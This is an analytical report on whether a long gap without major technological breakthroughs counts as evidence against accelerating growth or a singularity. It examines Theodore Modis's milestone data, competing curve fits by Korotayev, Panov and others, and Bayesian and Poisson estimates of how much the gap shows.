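# Whether a long gap without major technological breakthroughs is evidence against exponential growth or a singularity

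## The argument and the terms it depends on

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances faster and faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next one sooner. Some people who hold this view expect a technological singularity, a period of change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. The idea seems to imply that breakthroughs that change society on the scale of the printing press, nuclear energy or the internet should arrive closer and closer together. In this report, a milestone is a breakthrough of that size, and a gap is the time since the last recognised milestone. A long gap therefore looks like evidence that progress is not speeding up.

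The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the sharpest version of this argument in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). The preceding 25 years, he wrote, had brought "many small ones but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". The "ones" are milestones, though an improvement within an existing technology that nobody would list as a milestone is better called a "small advance". He calculated that an exponential trend would have produced five new milestones in that time. He took their absence as support for the rival view that the pace of change is now at its peak and will soon fall. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, so this particular gap may be over, though the same argument could be made about the next one.

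Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can identify milestones of comparable importance and put dates to them.
2. If growth were accelerating, several milestones would probably have arrived in the period.
3. None arrived.
4. If growth were slowing, a gap of this length is what one would expect.

Therefore the gap favours slowing growth over accelerating growth.

One objection to Premise 1 is that no instrument measures historical importance, so the list depends on who compiles it. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, warned that trends fitted to such lists rest on few events, that recent events may look more dramatic than older ones, and that a compiler can unintentionally pick events that fit an expectation.

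Premise 2 links growth to milestones, but it is not obvious why a faster rise in any particular quantity, such as knowledge, computing power or economic output, should bring milestones closer together. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of investment, so each tenfold increase in investment yields the same number of additional first-rate findings. If investment grows exponentially, those findings arrive at a steady rate, while second-rate findings may multiply along with the investment. Research would then grow exponentially and produce many small advances without milestones coming closer together.

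Premise 3 is a claim of historical fact, so a critic can dispute it by naming a candidate milestone. The editor's welcome to Kurzweil's anniversary essays (2020) lists genetic engineering, autonomous robots and renewable energy in a "whirlwind of breakthroughs" since 2005, which covers most of the years that Modis found empty. A critic can also reply that a milestone is under way but still too small to see. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of accelerating change, gives the internet as an example in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He says the public didn't notice when it grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s, but everybody noticed a decade later when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time.

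Premise 4 is open to question because, although slowing growth would produce a gap, chance or uneven acceleration might also produce one. In the anniversary essays, Kurzweil describes each technology as following its own S-shaped curve, and the overall exponential as a cascade of these curves. A gap could then be the flat top of one curve just before the next one climbs.

### Three patterns of growth

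Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. The quantity becomes enormous but never infinite. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises, and the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It looks exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling. In the table all three start from 1, and the brackets show the growth since the previous step.

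| Step | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (+100%) | 1.2 (+20%) | 1.9 (+94%) |
| 2 | 4 (+100%) | 1.5 (+25%) | 3.7 (+89%) |
| 3 | 8 (+100%) | 2 (+33%) | 6.6 (+80%) |
| 4 | 16 (+100%) | 3 (+50%) | 11 (+67%) |
| 5 | 32 (+100%) | 6 (+100%) | 16.5 (+50%) |
| 6 | 64 (+100%) | infinite | 22 (+33%) |

The exponential column doubles at each step. Each entry in the hyperbolic column is 6 divided by the number of steps left before step 6. The logistic column has a ceiling of 33, and its entry at step t is 33 divided by (1 + 32/2ᵗ), so the divisors are 33, 17, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1.5.

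After two steps the logistic curve is at 3.7 and the exponential at 4, a difference too small to detect in any historical record of technology. By step 6 they are at 22 and 64. The logistic curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, which is at half its ceiling and here comes at step 5. Modis thinks the world is now at about that point. The hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three until the very end.

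Sandberg gives the equations behind these shapes. Let X be the stock of knowledge, X′ the speed at which it grows, and g a constant. Then

X′ = gX^φ

covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. If φ = 1, the speed is proportional to the stock, and growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, every addition to the stock raises the percentage rate as well, and X goes to infinity in finite time; the hyperbolic column has φ = 2. The logistic equation is

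X′ = r(K − X)X

where K is the ceiling and r a constant. While X is tiny, K − X is almost equal to K, so the equation is almost the exponential one. As X approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth dies away.

Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on the measure. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes relative growth, the percentage change, from absolute growth, the amount added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, whereas hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. The word "exponential" also doesn't specify how much change to expect in a given period. A quantity growing at 3 percent a year roughly doubles in 25 years, while one that doubles every two years grows nearly six-thousandfold in the same time. Premise 2 therefore has to specify a growth rate as well as the type of growth. It also has to specify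 what the horizontal axis measures, since Modis plots his exponential against each milestone's number in the sequence, not the calendar year.

A good fit to past data does not show which curve is correct. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a hyperbolic model from 1960 it becomes infinite in 2026. Actual population has diverged from that curve since about 1970, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection in which it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

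### Two meanings of singularity

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use. He lists Modis as a proponent of one of them, which defines the singularity as the inflection point, when change stops speeding up and begins to slow. Two other meanings matter much more for judging what a long gap without breakthroughs is evidence of.

One argument for a singularity extends a past trend to its limit. Kurzweil holds that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to make the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 he estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade and that the time between paradigm shifts, his term for fundamental changes of approach, was halving every decade. The next 25 years would therefore bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate. In this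 account growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and the singularity is the part of the curve that looks vertical to the people living through it. Because the forecast extends the historical trend, a break in that trend counts directly against it, and Modis found a gap of the same length, 25 years, without a major breakthrough.

The other meaning is a feedback loop that starts once machines can improve themselves. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took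 up the idea and expected superhuman intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He also distinguished the two meanings. In the 1950s John von Neumann had spoken of ever accelerating progress as approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Forethought's more recent *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology, or chip production.

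A gap bears only weakly on this second kind of singularity, because little need happen before the loop starts. In a model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg summarises, computers add almost nothing to research until machines reach nearly human ability. Growth becomes infinite 4.6 years after that point at one level of spending, and 21.5 years after it at a hundredth of that level. Sandberg also describes a case without acceleration, in which machine ability climbs in a straight line from far below the human level and people barely notice until it crosses the narrow human range and keeps going. He concluded that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor undermine an intelligence explosion.

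Vinge said that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. He did not list a shortage of milestones as a sign of failure. The two meanings are still partly connected, because Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and a break in that trend would have pushed those dates back. Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about AI and says he believes in the intelligence explosion, observed that the modest forms of the two claims support each other while the strong forms contradict each other. Extending today's smooth curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines assumes that those machines will not change its slope.

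### When an absence counts as evidence

The argument treats a lack of breakthroughs as evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that absence of evidence is often evidence of absence, contrary to the familiar motto. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear came, because a bear would probably have left tracks. The inference holds only if tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, somebody has looked for them, and nothing else the observer knows breaks the link between bears and tracks. For example, if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, smooth snow is not evidence either way.

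How much the absence shows depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that in fresh snow a visiting bear leaves visible tracks on 80 percent of nights, and that on 2 percent of nights without a bear someone mistakes a dog's tracks for a bear's. The probability of seeing no bear tracks is then 98 percent if no bear came and 20 percent if one did, a ratio of 4.9 in favour of no bear. On a hard crust, where a bear leaves tracks only 10 percent of the time, the ratio is 98 to 90, or about 1.1, so the missing tracks are very weak evidence. The conclusion also depends on the prior odds, which the ratio multiplies. If bears are so common near the cabin that the prior odds of a visit were nine to one, a ratio of 4.9 lowers them to a little under two to one, and a visit is still more likely than not.

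Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argues that when a search turns up something other than its target, the observer must use the fuller description of what was found. Fossils intermediate between two species favour the hypothesis that the species share an ancestor. Fossils that are not intermediate may or may not favour separate ancestry, and the statement "no intermediates found" leaves out the information needed to decide. The same applies to Modis's observation, because twenty-five years with many small advances and no milestone are different evidence from twenty-five years in which nobody invented anything, and the two may have different likelihood ratios.

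## How Modis derived dates for the missing milestones

To calculate how improbable a 25-year gap was under accelerating growth, we need to know when the missing milestones should have occurred. Modis derived these dates from a dataset he had built two decades earlier in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), where he looked for a single law describing change from the Big Bang to the present. He collected lists of great events, merged them into one sequence, converted the time between events into amounts of change, and extended a curve through the results.

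### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Modis's first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he gathered twelve lists drawn up by other people and added one of his own. The longest of the thirteen is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year and marks 47 events. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a 1991 symposium on the history of life and the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer. Many of the compilers were specialists, and one list runs only from early primates to prehistoric art.

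Modis counted 302 events in the lists, although the entries he used from the printed appendix add up to 283. He plotted them in a histogram whose bins grow wider further back in time, and he chose the bins so that each would contain one cluster of events. These clusters are his 28 canonical milestones. Number 1 is the Big Bang, number 6 the Cambrian explosion of animal life, number 15 the domestication of fire, number 19 agriculture and number 24 the Renaissance with its printing press. Number 28 combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome, and he dates it to 1995. Because he fitted the bins to the clusters, the histogram is not independent evidence that history contains 28 such turning points rather than 20 or 40.

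In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledged that Boyer had supplied no dates, so Modis added them himself. He also acknowledged that his own list consisted of guesses and that both lists relied heavily on the other sources. One timeline was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The sources also disagree on dates, placing the Big Bang between 13 and 20 billion years ago and human control of fire between 230,000 and 1.3 million years ago. Modis conceded that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of the milestones.

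The most important weakness for the forecasts is that the last two canonical milestones, and the 45-year interval between them, come from Modis alone. He included his own list partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. No other list has an entry at 1950, where he puts DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, or at 1995. Several lists agree on the Cambrian explosion, but none of the other twelve can confirm the interval from which the forecasts start.

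### Turning dates into amounts of change

To get from dates to quantities, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone is important if it changes a great deal, or if a long time passes before anything comparable follows. He then assumes that all 28 are equally important, on the grounds that events of the very highest importance cannot differ much from one another, an assumption that critics dispute. Let I be this common importance and ΔTᵢ the number of years from milestone i to milestone i + 1. The change that milestone i brought is then

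ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

For example, Modis dates the Industrial Revolution, number 25 on the list, to 223 years before 2000. He dates number 26, a cluster of modern physics, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, to 100 years before 2000. The interval is 123 years, so if I equals 1, the Industrial Revolution brought 1/123, or about 0.0081 units of change. The next interval is 50 years, so the modern physics cluster brought 1/50, or 0.02 units. By this measure, the cluster changed the world about two and a half times as much as the Industrial Revolution did, only because the next milestone followed sooner.

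Modis calculates ΔC, which he calls a change in complexity, as the reciprocal of the waiting time until the next milestone, without measuring complexity. The 28th milestone therefore has no ΔC value until someone names a 29th, so the 28 milestones yield only 27 data points.

He plots these points against milestone number, which spaces them evenly, because on a calendar axis they bunch up too tightly for any ordinary exponential or logistic curve to fit. At one metre per million years, a time line of the universe would be 15.5 kilometres long, and the five milestones from the printing press to the internet would fall in the last half-millimetre. To convert a forecast into a date, he calculates the interval 1/ΔC from the predicted ΔC and adds it to the date of the previous milestone.

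This choice of axis changes what "exponential" means. If ΔC grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, the intervals between milestones shrink by a constant factor. In the 2002 fit, each interval is 47 percent as long as the one before it. The coming intervals are 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on, so an unlimited number of milestones would have to arrive within about 25 years. Modis's exponential therefore goes to infinity at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does, and other researchers have since refitted the data with a hyperbola in calendar time.

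### Two curves through the same points

Modis fitted an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of logistic growth. The bell-shaped curve peaks in the 1990s, almost exactly at milestone 28. He published the dates below in 2012 and again in 2022.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
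| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The 2002 paper has later dates because Modis counted the first interval from 2000, which put the next three logistic milestones at about 2038, 2083 and 2152. Counting from 1995 is more consistent, since the interval begins with the last milestone, but this correction has a large effect on the exponential dates. Counted from 2000, the exponential milestones fall in 2013, 2019, 2022 and twice in 2024, so two would have been missing at the end of 2021, compared with five when counted from 1995.

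The constants that Modis published in 2002 make it possible to calculate the length of every interval under each fit and check how well each curve describes the past. These are the most recent intervals, in years.

| Interval | Actual | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press to steam engine | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Steam engine to modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics to DNA and nuclear energy | 50 | 61 | 62 |
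| DNA and nuclear energy to the internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet to the next milestone | unknown | 13 | 38 |

The exponential is closer in the first two rows, the curves tie in the third, and the logistic is clearly better only in the fourth. Modis gave the logistic a confidence level of 70 percent and the exponential 30 percent. Each figure is the probability that random error would produce a fit at least this poor if the curve were correct, so neither curve is ruled out. The logistic also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. The percentages also depend on the error bars. For the milestones of the last hundred years, Modis set these "arbitrarily" to the average because each of those clusters contained a single entry.

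Modis wrote in 2022 that the two curves describe the data comparably well except at the most recent point. That point is the 45-year interval for which he is the only source. The exponential would have matched it if he had dated the internet milestone to 1979 instead of 1995. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise treats his data as consistent with either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

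Modis did fit the logistic to someone else's data, a list of 13 "critical transitions" by the writer Richard Coren. The curve fitted very well, with its midpoint around 1860. Modis considered this good agreement with his own midpoint of about 1990, though he added that agreement so close had to be partly luck. The 130-year difference is tiny on the scale of the universe's history, but it matters a great deal for whether change is speeding up or slowing down today, because a midpoint in 1860 would mean that the rate of change fell throughout the twentieth century.

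### How the gap came to decide between the curves

In 2002 there was no significant gap yet, and Modis supplemented the fit with an appeal to common sense. On the exponential curve, all future milestones would arrive within 26 years, so people still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place". He found this absurd. This is a good objection to extending the curve without limit, but it doesn't show that growth had already departed from the exponential by 1995. The exponential could have held for another one or two milestones and then failed.

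By 2012 the first date predicted by the exponential, 2009, had passed. Modis now described the slightly better fit and the position of the last data point as "weak arguments" for the logistic, and gave more weight to the forecasts. Despite a steady stream of discoveries, he wrote, no obvious candidate had appeared for the 2009 milestone. He argued that it was not too early to tell, because the importance of the internet had become clear while it was spreading, and that of nuclear energy well before anyone built a reactor. Yet in the same chapter he estimated that the date at which the exponential becomes infinite could easily be wrong by more than 20 years, which makes a three-year delay very weak evidence against the exponential.

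Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update under the original title, counted three missing milestones, due in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Two years later the count was five. He took both counts as confirmation of the logistic, and suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might supply the milestone due in 2033. Up to that point the logistic forecast required only that nothing happen. (His later revision, with AI as the latest milestone, moves the next one to about 2050, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, keeps the bell-shaped curve.)

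Modis calculates each missing milestone's date from the one before it, so 2015 is 2009 plus six and a half years, and 2018 is 2015 plus three. If milestone 29 is late, milestone 30 cannot be on time. The five missing milestones therefore reflect one failed prediction, that the interval after 1995 would last about 13 years. The rise from three missing milestones to five does not add separate failures. By the end of 2021 the interval had lasted nearly 27 years, twice as long as predicted.

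Being wrong by a factor of two is a real failure, but the exponential was further off for an earlier interval. With the same 2002 constants, the interval between the first orangutans and the split between chimpanzees and humans should have lasted about 5 million years. On Modis's dates it lasted more than 11 million. Later milestones returned to the trend, and he did not treat the delay as a sign that growth had peaked. So a single interval of twice the expected length is within the scatter already in his data. The recent gap differs because it comes at the end of the series, and nobody can yet see whether the trend will resume.

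### Whether the forecast needs entropy

The 2022 paper adds an argument from physics. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics states that in a closed system it does not decrease. Modis defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, and complexity, C, as its capacity to take in information at a given time. On these definitions complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

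C = dS/dt

If entropy climbs along an S-shaped curve towards a maximum, complexity must follow a bell curve that peaks at the halfway point. Modis illustrates this with cream in a cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream lies on top. Halfway through the mixing, it is full of swirls and tendrils and hard to describe, and once everything is evenly brown it is easy again. He cites a study by Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette that demonstrated the effect quantitatively. He thinks human society is now at the swirling stage.

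The forecast does not depend on the entropy argument, which came twenty years later. For milestones 29, 30 and 31, the 2002 paper gives logistic values of 0.0223, 0.0146 and 0.0081, and the 2022 paper gives the same values.

Modis did change what the numbers represent. In 2002, ΔC was the amount by which each milestone increased complexity, so a peak in ΔC meant that complexity would keep rising, but more slowly. In 2022, he treated the same values as complexity itself and their running total as entropy, so the peak meant that complexity was about to fall. The list of dates doesn't favour either interpretation.

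The physics gives little independent reason to prefer the logistic, because at most it suggests that a peak will come at some time. We cannot infer from a cup of coffee how far the mixing of human society has progressed. Also, the second law applies to closed systems, but Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe an open one.

The fit is also inconsistent with the equation, because t in the equation is calendar time, but Modis fits the curve against milestone number. If ΔC is treated as the level of complexity and added up over calendar time, as the equation requires, each milestone contributes ΔC multiplied by its duration. That product is always I, because Modis assumes the milestones are equally important. The total therefore rises by I with each milestone and shows no sign of a ceiling. The S-shape appears only because he adds up the values of ΔC without multiplying them by their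 durations.

### How his other logistic forecasts turned out

Modis's milestone forecast rests on the conviction that every natural process that looks exponential will turn out to be logistic. This is hard to dispute in the very long run, because nothing physical grows forever. The practical question is whether a fitted logistic curve can show where the ceiling is. Several of Modis's other forecasts are now old enough to check.

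One of Modis's forecasts did well. He fitted a curve to AIDS deaths in the United States using data up to 1988, when many forecasts were catastrophic. The curve levelled off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. In 2012 he showed that the later figures had followed the curve and that growth was essentially over by 1995.

In the same chapter, Modis wrote that the internet rush was over. The share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, it would grow from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people now use the internet, or 76 percent of the world's population, which is higher than any of his three ceilings. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States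 and the European Union were online, the share in the rest of the world would have to be above 70 percent, more than twice his ceiling. The share is 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income countries, the only group for which his forecast comes close.

Modis had expected Africa, China and India to come online eventually, on a new S-curve that would begin after about a decade of slow growth. That may save his theory, but it makes a ceiling much less informative, because the ceiling is then only a pause before the next curve. The milestones could pause in the same way, as in Kurzweil's cascade of curves.

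He made two kinds of forecast for the US economy, and the one for real GDP, which excludes inflation, is difficult to judge. In 2012 he found that a logistic curve fitted real GDP three times better than an exponential, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward. *GDP Growth Will Limp Along for the Next 10 Years*, a pandemic-era article, put average growth in this century at around 2 percent a year. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third. Those figures show no progressive slowdown, but quarterly growth varies widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts rates as low as 0.1 percent in early 2025. The slowdown that Modis's curve implies is also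 slight. The constants in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth* (Modis, 2013) give real growth per person of about 1.3 percent in 2013 and 1 percent in 2026, so a few good quarters cannot refute the forecast.

Modis made much more specific forecasts for GDP per person in current dollars. He calculated that the curve had completed 77.6 percent of its growth by the end of 2012 and would level off at about $64,000, with annual growth falling to 1.1 percent by 2020 and 0.5 percent by 2030. US output per person passed $64,000 in 2019 and $80,000 in 2023. Inflation explains part of the overshoot, but he had forecast inflation from the same curves and expected consumer prices to start drifting down. He noted that the International Monetary Fund's conventional projections were too optimistic to fit inside his 90 percent confidence band, but they came closer to the actual figures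 than his did.

The internet and GDP curves both fit the past well, but their ceilings were far too low. Modis had about eighty years of annual official statistics for GDP, but the milestone curve has only 27 points, and its ceiling depends mostly on the last of them.

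## What each kind of growth predicts, and how much a gap shows

Modis's exponential is a hyperbola in calendar time. A 26-year gap is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the 2020s, but it fits easily with ordinary exponential growth.

### From milestone number to calendar time

On Modis's exponential, milestones 29 to 33 bring 0.1540, 0.3247, 0.6846, 1.4435 and 3.0436 units of change, each about 2.11 times the one before. An interval is the reciprocal of the change, so each interval is shorter than the last by the same factor, r.

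Suppose a milestone has just arrived and the next is due in d years. The one after that follows d/r years later, the next d/r² years after that, and so on without end. Because the terms shrink by a constant factor, their total is finite:

d + d/r + d/r² + … = d × r/(r − 1)

If r is 2.11, then r/(r − 1) is 1.9, so all future milestones have to fit into 1.9 times the current interval. On Modis's curve the interval after 1995 is about 13.5 years, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur within about 26 years, by about 2021.

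The formula also gives the rate at which milestones arrive. If L years are left before the limit, the current interval is L divided by 1.9, and one milestone arrives per interval:

rate = [r/(r − 1)] / L ≈ 1.9 / L

This rate doubles each time L halves. L was 26 years in 1995, so the rate doubles after 13 years, again after another 6.5 and again after another 3.25. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. The five missing milestones count against growth with shrinking doubling times, and we need a separate calculation for ordinary exponential growth.

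### One list, several end dates

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola directly to Modis's milestones in calendar time. Kurzweil had reprinted them in his 2005 book as evidence of exponential acceleration. Korotayev points out that a few pages later the book has a drawing of a hyperbola, and that the milestone chart has the same shape, turned around. His best fit for the number of milestones per year is

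rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The constant is close to the 1.9 derived above, but the limit comes eight years later. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1830 and one per millennium around the year 30. For the Industrial Revolution it gives an interval of 123 years, exactly the actual figure. For the next two milestones it gives 63 and 38 years, against actual intervals of 50 and 45.

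Korotayev then repeated the exercise with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and obtained 1.886 / (2027 − t). In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of the paper, Korotayev says he had doubted both lists until he saw how closely the two formulas matched. Panov and Modis had worked independently and had no source in common. Panov's list has 20 turning points and Modis's has 27 without the Big Bang, and only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both.

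The match is good evidence that two compilers with different sources both produced lists in which the intervals shrink by about half each time. The agreement on the end date is less impressive, because almost anyone who drew up such a list around the year 2000 would have found a limit in the first half of this century. If intervals halve each time, all the remaining ones add up to the length of the last, so the list reaches its limit one such interval after its final entry. The last interval runs from 1950 to 1995 in Modis's list and from 1950 to 1991 in Panov's, which puts the limits at about 2040 and 2032.

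Other fitting methods give other dates. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, found that his intervals shrank by a factor of 2.67 and reached their limit in 2004, give or take 15 years. He regarded his list as a hypothesis, said each date could be wrong by up to 30 percent, and warned against using the pattern for serious predictions of the far future. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, refitted both lists. They published a limit of 2058 for Modis's list, but they counted his dates back from 2020, and he had given them as years before 2000. Correcting this moves the limit to 2038.

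| Fitted by | Limit from Modis's list | Limit from Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2021 | |
| Panov | | 2004 ± 15 |
| Korotayev | 2029 | 2027 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2038 ± 18 | 2016 ± 3 |

Bellina and colleagues stress that such a date depends heavily on the last observation. They repeat an old example from the study of world population. With the data available in 800, Charlemagne would have expected the population to become infinite in 300 years, while Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have expected it in 30.

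The number of milestones missing in 2021 depends on the fit. Modis's curve implies five, Korotayev's implies two (due in about 2012 and 2020), and the hyperbola that ends in 2038 implies one (due in about 2017). Bellina and colleagues also made a forecast in discrete steps, which never becomes infinite. With the dates corrected, it puts the next milestone in 2025, so by that forecast nothing was overdue when Modis wrote. However, it shortens each interval by only a third, while the intervals in Modis's list have halved on average, so it assumes slower acceleration than in the past.

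### Whether the limit marks an explosion or a slowdown

Korotayev interprets the 2029 date as a sign that acceleration is about to give way to slowing, not as a forecast that technology will explode. He thinks the change began a few decades before the limit, mainly because world population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve more than half a century before the predicted limit. He also notes that Panov, after finding a limit in 2004, turned to studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

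If Korotayev is right, his hyperbola describes the past, and a gap after 1995 is no surprise. The missing milestones are then evidence only against forecasts that extend the curve to the point where the rate becomes infinite. But the formula does not imply a slowdown. The rate cannot reach infinity, so the pattern must break at some point, and after that the rate could fall, stay level or keep rising exponentially.

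The population analogy is also weaker than it looks. Bellina and colleagues point out that the number of people followed a hyperbola, whereas for milestones the rate at which they occur follows one. In their models, population grows through encounters between pairs of people, while new milestones come from combining any number of earlier ones. They conclude that different processes produce the two curves, and that a model without limiting factors cannot predict when growth will slow.

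*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) shows how hyperbolic growth can end without a decline. In its model, inventors make new things by combining old ones. If every old invention stays useful and each new one combines two of them, the total grows hyperbolically. If inventions become obsolete on a fixed time scale, growth looks hyperbolic at first, but old inventions then drop out of use as fast as new ones arrive, so the stock of useful inventions stops growing and new ones arrive at a steady rate. If old inventions lose their usefulness gradually but never completely, growth becomes infinite only if each new invention combines enough earlier ones, and the number needed rises with the speed of ageing.

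The end of hyperbolic growth would not by itself support Modis's forecast of decline, because a steady rate is a serious alternative. A steady rate is also a useful baseline for judging how surprising the gap is.

### How many milestones each pattern predicts

The simplest way to model irregular arrivals is a Poisson process, in which events occur at some average rate but otherwise independently of each other, like calls to a switchboard. If the expected number of events in a period is m, the chance of seeing none is

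e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718. When one event is expected, the chance of none is 37 percent. When three are expected, it is 5 percent. The rate may change over time, since only the total expected number matters. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, a review of research on long economic cycles, calls this the correct baseline for testing whether innovations cluster, and says that several earlier studies went wrong by using other tests.

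The last two completed intervals on Modis's list were 50 and 45 years, an average of 47.5. At a steady rate of one milestone per 47.5 years, the 26 years from 1995 to 2021 should contain 26/47.5, or 0.55 milestones. The chance of none is 58 percent. For a rate that starts at the same level in 1995 and doubles every D years, the expected number after T years is

m = (D / (47.5 × ln 2)) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

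where ln 2 is about 0.693. If D is 50, m is 0.66 and the chance of none is 52 percent.

In 2001, Kurzweil gave a doubling time of 10 years for paradigm shifts, though he added that the acceleration was itself growing. With that doubling time, the expected number of milestones is 1.5 and the chance of none is 21 percent.

For Korotayev's hyperbola, adding up the rate year by year gives 3.0 milestones, while generating the dates one after another gives two. The first count is somewhat too high because he calculated each rate from the interval that followed it, and the curve keeps rising during that interval.

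The table also includes Modis's logistic curve, which puts the next milestone in 2033, 38 years after the last. The "odds" columns give the likelihood ratio in favour of a steady rate over the pattern in that row.

| Pattern | Expected, 1995–2021 | Chance of none | Odds | Chance of none, 1995–2012 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, one per 47.5 years | 0.55 | 58% | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Modis's logistic, one per 38 years | 0.68 | 50% | 1.1 | 64% | 1.1 |
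| Exponential, doubling every 50 years | 0.66 | 52% | 1.1 | 67% | 1.0 |
| Exponential, doubling every 10 years | 1.5 | 21% | 2.7 | 51% | 1.4 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola, dates in sequence | 2 | 14% | 4.3 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola, rate added up | 3.0 | 5% | 11 | 24% | 2.9 |
| Modis's exponential | 5 | 0.7% | 86 | 37% | 1.9 |

Someone who thought in 1995 that a steady rate and Modis's exponential were equally likely should have given the exponential a probability of about 1 percent by 2021. Someone equally undecided between a steady rate and a doubling every 50 years should have lowered the probability of the doubling only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

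The most important comparison for Modis's argument is between slowing growth and ordinary exponential growth, and the gap does not help distinguish them. It has a probability of 50 percent under his logistic and 52 percent under an exponential with a doubling time of 50 years. The predicted dates for the next milestone are also close. The logistic gives 2033, and under the exponential the expected number of milestones reaches one in about 2031.

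A doubling every 50 years is faster than the growth researchers have measured in the arrival of major innovations, which are smaller and more numerous than canonical milestones. Silverberg reports that in work with Lehnert the rate of arrival rose by 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which means a doubling every 70 to 140 years. Exponential growth at that pace would make the gap even less surprising.

The starting rate matters more. If the rate rose throughout the twentieth century, the century's average understates the rate in 1995. With a doubling every 50 years and two new milestones between 1900 and 1995, the rate in 1995 would have been one per 26 years. The expected number of milestones in the gap then rises to 1.2, and the chance of none falls to 31 percent. The odds in favour of a steady rate become 1.9 to one, which is still weak evidence.

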